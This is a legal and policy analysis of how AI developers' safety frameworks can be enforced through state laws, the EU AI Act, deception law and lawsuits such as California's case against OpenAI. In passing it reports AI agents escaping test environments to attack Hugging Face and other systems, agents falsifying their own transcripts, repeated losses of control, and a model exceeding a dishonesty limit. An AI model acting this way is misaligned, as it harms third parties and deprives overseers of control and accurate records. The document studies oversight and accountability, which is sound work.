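Having one officer certify compliance with the framework deals with much of the difficulty. Even if hundreds of people worked on the model, that officer has accepted the duty to ask whether they did what the framework required. The framework binds the company, but the certificate is the officer's own statement. A tribunal would ask whether the officer made reasonable inquiries and told the truth about the results, and would not have to decide how much testing is scientifically adequate.

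At xAI, an officer would have had to certify that a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% complied with a limit of 50%, or explain in advance why the limit did not apply to coding models. At OpenAI, an officer could honestly have certified GPT-5.3-Codex on the company's reading of the disputed clause. A tribunal should not punish someone for a reasonable reading that later proves wrong, but the certificate would have put that reading on record before the release. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report would be harder to judge because it rated the risk very low without considering the contractor platforms. A tribunal would want to know whether the officer had asked if the classifiers covered all traffic.

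The officer could easily become a scapegoat. Executives might withhold information from the officer, or replace one who refused to sign with someone more compliant. The regulator should therefore hear directly from any officer who refuses to sign or leaves the job. A resignation should not end an investigation, as it can when a hospital lets a doctor leave quietly.

Removal would also hurt a safety officer less than it hurts a doctor. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder who could lose the right to certify and still keep his shares and a senior job. Fining officers, or banning them from approving releases under any title, would strengthen the sanction. Sanctions on an officer should not replace a finding against the company, which made the promise and can change how it tests and releases its models.

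There would be perhaps a dozen such officers at first, far too few to justify a separate professional board. A regulator that already enforced safety frameworks against companies could keep the register and investigate the officers, and an independent tribunal could hear contested cases.

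## Laws that oblige developers to follow their own policies

A regulator can punish a company for breaking its safety framework only if some law makes the framework binding. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Each company still chooses its own rules, but once it has adopted them, breaking them is illegal. New York and Illinois have copied this wording, and the European Union achieves a similar result in a different way.

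### What SB 53 requires

The bill that the California Legislature passed applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Companies based outside California can also be covered. The state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

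SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before a release, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not specify where a threshold should be or how well a safeguard must work, so a company can comply with a weak framework if the framework covers all ten subjects and the company follows it.

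Several other duties would help someone investigating a breach:

- When it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.
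- It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

A large developer also may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its framework. It has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement could still be illegal. A court considering Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which overlooked the contractor platforms, would probably ask whether the company should have checked them.

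Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It could relax a rule on 1 March, release a model that would have broken the old rule on 2 March, and publish the change at the end of the month. A court would then have to decide whether the company could rely on a rule that was unpublished when it released the model. California could prevent this by making a weaker rule take effect only after the company publishes it. Zhu notes that SB 53 also doesn't define "material modification".

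### Who can enforce it

Under SB 53, only the state Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The Midas Project therefore could not have taken OpenAI to court under the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review their reports.

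SB 53 gives the Attorney General no new power to demand documents. The office would have to use its general power to subpoena records during an investigation, and it would need a reason to start one. The law sets no special standard of proof for these cases, so the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, would presumably apply. The Attorney General does not have to explain a decision not to sue.

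### New York's supervisory office

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, the bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. It covers the same companies as SB 53 and prohibits the same false statements. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

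The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It will receive the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks, and large developers will pay for it through fees. The department can write regulations and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of who owns and runs it. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

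Staff who read these reports all year should be better at noticing a suspicious gap than lawyers who start afresh with each complaint. The office might also receive more precise frameworks from companies, because New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, a phrase missing from California's law. But the office has no track record yet, and if it suspects a serious breach, it will still depend on the Attorney General to sue.

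### Illinois and the yearly audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 1 January 2028 each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's transparency requirements, which include following its own framework.

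The company and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. It is unclear whether free model credits, like those METR accepted from OpenAI, would count as a financial interest. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

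An audit like this would have a good chance of catching a missing safeguard that nobody outside the company could see. It would have forced xAI to defend its view that the dishonesty limit did not apply to a coding model, and the auditor could have disagreed publicly. A yearly audit is less suited to urgent complaints because it might begin months after the disputed release.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. State officials may have trouble correcting this, because the act gives them access to the report "with redactions". Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on standards for judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

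### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies less on what a company has promised and directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must maintain a safety framework and send each update to the European Commission's AI Office. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

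If a signatory breaks its framework, the AI Office can treat this as evidence that the company is not controlling its risks as the Act requires. A company that fully follows a weak framework could still breach the Act, whereas in California it would have met its duty to follow its framework.

The European Commission also has much stronger powers than the American states. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement.

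| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a supervisory office | Attorney General; the state emergency agency also receives reports | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Evidence | Company reports; general subpoena power | Company reports to the supervisory office | Company reports and a yearly outside audit | Power to demand documents and evaluate models |
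| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

The Illinois fines and the law's general start date come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. No developer appears to have been publicly fined under any of these laws for breaking its safety framework. The duties have not begun in New York and Illinois, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. California has had its powers for almost a year and has sued OpenAI over the events of July, but the case is only weeks old.

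### OpenAI's request to cover models in training

SB 53's reporting rules did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relays Politico's reporting. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Legislators had narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to include only incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly analysis.

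The category for models that deceive their developers arguably applied, because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. But the Attorney General would have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

Politico also reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's enforcement rules, but that seems too broad. OpenAI had to follow its framework whether or not it had to report the incident, so the state could have sought a penalty if the company had not applied protections the framework required.

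On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The company had opposed an earlier California safety bill in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it.

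Critics suspected that OpenAI's request was self-interested. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties could become a "moat" against smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Pranav Dixit of Business Insider thought the request let OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

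The moat argument depends on whom an amendment would cover. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and if the monitoring duty had the same limit, it would exempt most of the companies Kimura worries about. OpenAI's motives also matter less than whether the change is good. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of OpenAI's regular critics, found its account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

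OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover every run in which its models used tools. Under the proposed changes, a gap like that could violate the law whatever the company's framework said, and monitoring records would make the violation fairly easy to prove. The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

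### Whether a $1 million fine deters anyone

If a company cares only about money, a breach pays when

> *G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the company's gain from the breach, *p* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is its size.

The chance of a penalty is the product of several chances. If there is a 50% chance that someone discovers the breach, a 50% chance that the Attorney General then sues, and an 80% chance that the state then wins, the overall chance is 20%. The expected cost of a $1 million fine would then be $200,000. These percentages are illustrative, since there are no past cases to estimate them from.

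A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large, takes in about $9.6 million a week. If skipping a safeguard lets it release a model a week early, the breach is profitable once the extra profit exceeds about 2% of one week's revenue. Even if the fine were certain, it would be less than a day's revenue. The leading developers are much bigger, so the fine would matter even less to them.

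An early version of SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $10 million, which legislators cut to $1 million before passing the bill. The higher figure would have raised the expected cost in this example to $2 million, or about a fifth of a week's revenue. The EU's maximum rises with the developer's turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, and a 20% chance of paying that amount has an expected cost of $60 million.

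Better detection helps too, but not enough to make up for a small fine. If an Illinois audit raised the chance of discovery from 50% to 90%, the expected cost of a first violation would rise only from $200,000 to $360,000.

The penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. A developer that went 100 days without a safeguard could owe $100 million if each day were a separate violation, but no more than $1 million if the whole period were one violation. From 2028, the same breach could also violate the laws of all three states.

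A company that breaks its promises may face consequences worse than the fine. It can lose customers and staff, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over embarrassing documents. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a release because the developer violated its safety framework, but other laws may, and California's suit against OpenAI asks for an injunction. Many people at these companies also care about safety for its own sake. But reputation is an unreliable substitute for a penalty. xAI suffered no obvious consequences when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the company's dishonesty limit.

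The sum also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. A release that earns a developer a few million dollars might expose other people to a small chance of an enormous loss, and a $1 million fine gives the developer very little reason to consider that risk.

### The incentive to promise less

If the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, the easiest way to comply is to promise less. A company that writes a precise and demanding framework takes on more legal risk than a competitor that writes a vague one. For example, xAI's old dishonesty limit would have exposed it to a penalty if SB 53 had been in force when it released Grok Code Fast 1. The general statement that later replaced the limit would be very hard to enforce.

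It is hard to tell how much this has already influenced companies. Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, which is consistent with the worry. But some of those revisions predate SB 53, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. Companies evidently had reasons to weaken their frameworks before anyone could fine them, though the threat of a fine may have added another.

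The argument for letting companies write their own rules is that legislators would probably write worse ones. A test that was demanding two years ago may be useless now, and a fixed list of safeguards could make companies spend money on the wrong dangers. Even a simple number like SB 53's 10^26 threshold may become outdated. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. To address this, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the law's main definitions.

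This is a good argument for letting companies revise their frameworks, but a weaker one for letting them leave the changes unclear. Zhu argues that the duty to publish a justification is the wrong remedy, because a company can give general reasons for a revision without listing the commitments it has relaxed. Zhu would require a list of every change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in the revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes. Producing such a copy takes almost no work, although readers would still have to work out which changes matter.

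A list of changes would show that a company had weakened its policy but would not prevent it from doing so. To prevent that, a law needs minimum duties that do not depend on the company's promises. The EU's Act has them, and OpenAI's proposed monitoring rule would add one in California. Companies could still decide how to meet these duties as the technology changes, but they could not avoid them by editing their own policies.

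### Federal pre-emption

Congress could also pre-empt the state laws, which means replacing or blocking them with a federal law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

President Trump cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but in December 2025 he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings. His administration has also set up a regime for frontier models, which does not replace SB 53 because it is voluntary. Crowell & Moring report that the order creating the regime left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power would bring a model within it.

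In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

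In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill does not appear to have become law.

If Congress blocked the state laws and required only disclosure instead, developers could lose their only clear legal duty in the United States to follow their frameworks. The Senate draft could be stronger than SB 53. Its duty of care would require a company to act with reasonable caution, so a vague framework would be a poor defence, and a federal agency's power to block a release would matter far more to a large developer than a $1 million fine. But the agency could use that power well only if it had the staff and access to judge a model before its release.

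## Lawsuits over broken safety promises

A company that breaks a published safety promise may have misled the public, and American governments have long been able to sue over that. These suits rely on deception law, which applies even if the company had no duty to make the promise. Deception law can therefore cover promises that SB 53 does not, such as those in Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy or in the framework of a developer with revenue below $500 million.

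### What counts as deception

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1983, deception has three elements:

1. The company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
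3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It can also act against a practice that is unfair but not deceptive, if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. It is unlawful if it violates almost any other law, which could include SB 53.

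| | Section 5 | California's UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The FTC | The Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private people who lost money or property |
| What a court or agency can impose | An order to stop; usually no fine unless the company later violates an order | An injunction, repayment to victims and, in government cases, up to $2,500 per violation |

SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which equals the penalties for 400 violations at $2,500 each. However, a judge might count each person who saw a misleading statement as a separate $2,500 violation.

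Deception law works best against false statements of fact. If Google's updated Deep Think ran on a new model, the company's statement that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro was false, regardless of what its framework required. Nobody would have to decide what counts as a "meaningful" new capability. Google would probably answer that the statement was not material, because few customers choose a chatbot by its evaluation history. xAI could say the same about its dishonesty limit, although a customer might well care how often a model lies.

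A developer's judgements about risk are harder to challenge. Anthropic's rating of its risk as "very low" in February 2026 was partly an opinion, and a regulator would have to show that the rating implied Anthropic had done a check that it had not done. An honest mistake could still count as deceptive, since neither law requires intent.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is a closer case, because the qualification to its opening claim about safeguards appeared only on page 29. In its policy statement, the FTC warns that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. But the FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of its intended audience, and many readers of a system card are specialists who might be expected to read that far.

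Deception law can sometimes apply to a company that changes its promise. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share its customers' personal information, rented it out anyway, and then changed its privacy policy to allow the rentals. The FTC objected to applying the new policy to information that customers had provided under the old one. An AI developer that loosens its framework before a release is in a stronger position, because its customers usually haven't given it anything in reliance on the old text. A subscriber who paid for a year in advance might have a better argument.

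### California's case against OpenAI

*People v. OpenAI* is the most important test so far of whether a court will hold a developer to its safety promises. It began with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. By the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, about four months after the attack, which is fast for a government lawsuit but slow compared with the pace of model releases.

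The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. California's two main claims are that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and that its conduct is a public nuisance, which in California law means something harmful that affects a considerable number of people at once.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI instead "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack.

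The allegation about internal policies is the closest to a claim that OpenAI broke its safety framework, but California does not identify the policies in the opening of its complaint. If California means the Preparedness Framework, a judge may have to interpret its clauses. If it means unpublished procedures, breaking them would be evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were untrue, but would not be deceptive in itself, because the public never relied on those procedures. The monitoring gaps that OpenAI has admitted may help California here, depending on exactly what the company had promised.

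California also alleges that the attack was one of many. The complaint describes intrusions into code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that held health information, as well as an attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How serious this is depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, which could include both an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website and an agent breaking into another company.

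The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI allegedly refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The complaint acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed the total of 80. So the dispute seems to be mainly about the details, which an investigator would need to work out whether the company broke a promise.

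Bonta wants a court order (an injunction) to change how OpenAI operates, along with civil penalties and abatement, meaning steps to remove the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Why SB 53 is not in the caption

The caption of the complaint cites the UCL and the state's nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53, but California could still rely on it indirectly by arguing that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" under the UCL because it violated SB 53.

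The Attorney General does not appear to have explained the choice publicly. Part of the reason may be that the state had already said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law also excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which slightly overstates the exclusion, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

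To enforce OpenAI's separate duty under SB 53 to follow its framework, California would have to prove that the company violated a specific clause, which is hard when so many clauses leave the decision to OpenAI's leaders. Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state can use anything OpenAI told the public about its testing, including statements in blog posts. SB 53 also provides only for fines, whereas a judge who finds a nuisance can order the company to fix it.

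This makes sense as a litigation strategy, but it may leave the original accusations undecided. A judge could rule that OpenAI misled the public about its test environments without deciding whether the July models were Critical or whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards.

### OpenAI's answer and the likely defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

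The argument that other companies have the same problem may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a judge will consider whether its conduct was reasonable. It is a poor answer to the deception claim, because if OpenAI told the public that it kept its tests under constant oversight and did not, the statement was misleading even if its competitors had no better oversight. The reports are some evidence of openness, but OpenAI published them after the attack, and they don't show that its earlier statements were accurate. The independent inquiry also had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards.

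OpenAI may have a better defence in arguing that consumer law is a poor fit for the case. Before the suit, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that some observers saw a mismatch between consumer-protection law and internal tests of products that nobody could buy. California's case against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia is more typical. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state used its false-advertising law as well as the UCL, and asked for restitution among other remedies. Neither the false-advertising law nor restitution appears in the OpenAI caption.

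California can reply that OpenAI was selling ChatGPT at the time, and that the company's reputation for careful testing helped sell it. That seems plausible, particularly for business customers who give OpenAI's agents access to their systems. But the state may need evidence that the assurances mattered to customers.

The nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because it does not require anyone to have been misled. Its weakness is that the best-known victim is a single company. California argues that any product or service that depends on a computer system or the internet could be at risk next time. A judge would have to decide whether this danger to everyone else is real enough to justify an order now. California's argument will be much stronger if the figure of 80 losses of control is accurate and many of them were serious.

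In his 22 November newsletter, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). As of early December, there appears to be no public court reply from OpenAI and no public ruling.

### Other states

Park (2026), in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*, reported in early August that fifteen other attorneys general had told OpenAI not to destroy evidence about the Hugging Face attack. Even if none of them sues, the demand makes it much harder for the company to explain missing logs as routine deletion. Alabama served a subpoena later that month.

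Most of the other state cases concern harm to people who use ChatGPT. On 12 June 2026, 42 attorneys general served a subpoena on OpenAI. Its subjects include advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating. At least eight states had sued the company over ChatGPT by the time California filed its case.

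Florida was the first state to sue. Its complaint of 1 June has ten counts, including deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI assured users ChatGPT was safe while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

Florida also named Sam Altman as a defendant, and its Attorney General wants to hold him personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Florida law allows this for officers who directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. A chief executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to check a safety claim before the company publishes it. But in a dispute over a safety framework, a state would still have to connect the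 executive to the particular statement.

These states do not have to show that they were injured themselves, because their consumer laws authorise them to sue on the public's behalf. But their cases are limited by their subject. A court could find that ChatGPT harmed teenagers and that OpenAI misled their parents without examining the Preparedness Framework, which deals with catastrophic risks.

### The 2025 agreement

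California and Delaware have another way to enforce OpenAI's safety promises. In October 2025, their attorneys general allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, on certain conditions. The nonprofit kept its Safety and Security Committee, and on safety and security questions the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

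OpenAI made these promises directly to two law-enforcement officers, who do not have to show that a consumer relied on the promises. Some are also easy to check, such as whether OpenAI appointed a second independent director to the nonprofit by the deadline. But the agreement mostly governs who makes safety decisions, so it would not settle what a clause of the Preparedness Framework means.

Outsiders can only ask the attorneys general to act. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project, which has a branch in the coalition. The officials who negotiated the agreement may be reluctant to conclude that it has failed, although California's lawsuit suggests that Bonta is willing to confront the company.

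### Private lawsuits and the problem of standing

A private person who wants to sue must have standing, which in federal court means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. This requirement excludes most of the people who have accused developers of breaking their frameworks.

A federal court in Hawaii applied the rule strictly. An AI safety advocate named Hunt asked it to stop OpenAI from offering its products in the state until the company had put safety measures in place. Hunt claimed a personal stake based on expertise in AI safety. The court disagreed and dismissed the case in September 2025, but allowed Hunt to amend four of the five claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The Midas Project would face the same obstacle if it sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, because proving that OpenAI broke a clause of its policy would not prove that the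 group was injured.

Other private plaintiffs have better standing but different problems:

| Plaintiff | Standing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Needs to have lost money or property, for example by paying for a subscription | Proving that the safety promise influenced the purchase |
| Injured person or bereaved family | Usually clear | Proving that the model caused the injury; the framework may be irrelevant |
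| Company that a model attacked | Clear | Proving carelessness, or an intentional intrusion |
| Shareholder | Needs to have bought or sold shares, in a typical fraud suit | Proving that executives knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the falsehood caused a loss |

Injured people have filed most of the private cases. The parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on methods of suicide. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this case and a similar one from November 2025. There are now dozens of such suits. One plaintiff, suing as Doe, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her stalker's delusions, and her case includes a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. She says OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing, according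 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

Product-liability law is hard to apply to these cases. Plaintiffs often have to identify a design defect, and sometimes a safer alternative, but the National Law Review points out that developers may be unable to trace a given answer to any particular piece of programming. A safety framework could help a plaintiff. If a company promised a safeguard and left it out, the promise is evidence that the company thought the safeguard was reasonable and feasible.

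Hugging Face would probably be the strongest private plaintiff in a dispute over a safety framework, because it suffered a clear injury and has its own records of the attack. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that such a case would most likely depend on negligence, so the victim would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next was foreseeable. A victim could also sue under laws against unauthorised computer access, but the main federal law requires intentional access, and OpenAI would say that it never intended its models to leave the test environment.

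Shareholder suits may become more common as AI developers list on the stock market. Anthropic has published its filing for a listing, and OpenAI has filed confidentially. If a listed developer made false claims about its safeguards and its share price fell when the truth came out, investors could sue for their losses. No shareholder suit over a broken safety framework appears to have become public. Such suits would be a poor substitute for a regulator, because investors would have no losses to sue over if a breach endangered the public but raised profits.

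### Courts as fact-finders

Unlike METR at OpenAI, courts can compel evidence from an unwilling company, punish people who lie under oath, and publish a decision without the company's permission. The losing side can appeal, so a mistaken finding against a developer need not be final.

Attorneys general can subpoena a wide range of evidence. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines a communication as any expression of words, thoughts or ideas, whatever its form, which would cover the chat messages in which engineers discussed an alert. But if a company doesn't comply, a court has to enforce the subpoena. If California's account is right, OpenAI answered several subpoenas with little more than it had already published. Now that California has sued, a judge can order the company to produce specific records and penalise it for refusing.

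Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI brought out information that the company had no obligation to publish. The case was mainly about OpenAI's duties as a nonprofit, but Zico Kolter testified about delayed releases and Mira Murati about a skipped safety review. Lawyers could also test each witness's account by cross-examination, which an investigator visiting at the company's invitation would find hard to do.

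Altman began testifying only in May 2026, 21 months after Musk filed the case in federal court in August 2024 (AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026)). A dispute over whether to release a model would need to be resolved sooner. A judge can issue a temporary order much faster, but California would first have to persuade the judge that it was likely to win, probably before it had seen most of OpenAI's records.

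The technical questions would also be difficult. In California a judge rather than a jury decides UCL claims, which helps a little, but the judge would still hear experts disagree about whether a model had long-range autonomy. The court could appoint a neutral expert, if it could find one. A court would be much better suited to deciding what a company said and, using its logs, what it did.

Even if a lawsuit succeeds, the public may not see all the evidence the judge sees. Companies routinely ask courts for protective orders, which stop the other side from revealing confidential documents, and can ask to file the most sensitive ones under seal. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack. Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend told MLex that transparency should ideally come before a serious incident and not "after the fact".

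The case may also settle before a judge decides anything. A settlement could get California most of what it wants, including a requirement that OpenAI change its testing. But companies that settle usually don't admit wrongdoing, so there might still be no public finding on whether OpenAI had broken its earlier obligations.

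## Corporate settlements, monitors and repeat offending

American authorities settle most of their cases against large companies, and California's suit against OpenAI may end the same way. Unlike a fine, a settlement can, for example, place an outside monitor in the company for several years to check that it keeps its promises. The outcomes of the Facebook and Boeing cases depended largely on who decided whether the company had kept them.

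### From discovery to settlement

A company usually learns of serious wrongdoing from its own staff, a journalist or an investigator's letter. It hires an outside law firm, whose lawyers collect emails, interview employees and report to the directors. The company then decides whether to tell the authorities. If it does, or if they already know, the two sides exchange facts and negotiate. The result is normally one of these:

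- **Deferred prosecution agreement.** Prosecutors file a criminal charge but suspend it for a few years. If the company keeps its promises, they drop the charge.
- **Non-prosecution agreement.** Prosecutors promise not to pursue the company as long as it keeps its side of the bargain.
- **Guilty plea.** The company accepts a conviction, and a judge must approve the deal.
- **Consent order.** The company agrees with a regulator to follow certain rules, often without admitting wrongdoing, and risks penalties if it breaks them.

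Any of these can include a corporate monitor, an outside person who checks that the company follows the terms. The company pays the monitor, who reports to the authorities.

A criminal settlement requires a crime, and breaking a safety framework is not in itself a crime. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. A developer that deliberately deceived a federal agency about a model's tests might face a charge like the one Boeing faced for misleading an aviation regulator. But most disputes over a framework are more likely to end in a consent order or a civil settlement.

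### What the Justice Department rewards

In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. A company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly can avoid prosecution, a penalty and a monitor. Davis Polk notes that prosecutors may deny this leniency if the misconduct was pervasive or egregious, or if the company has offended before.

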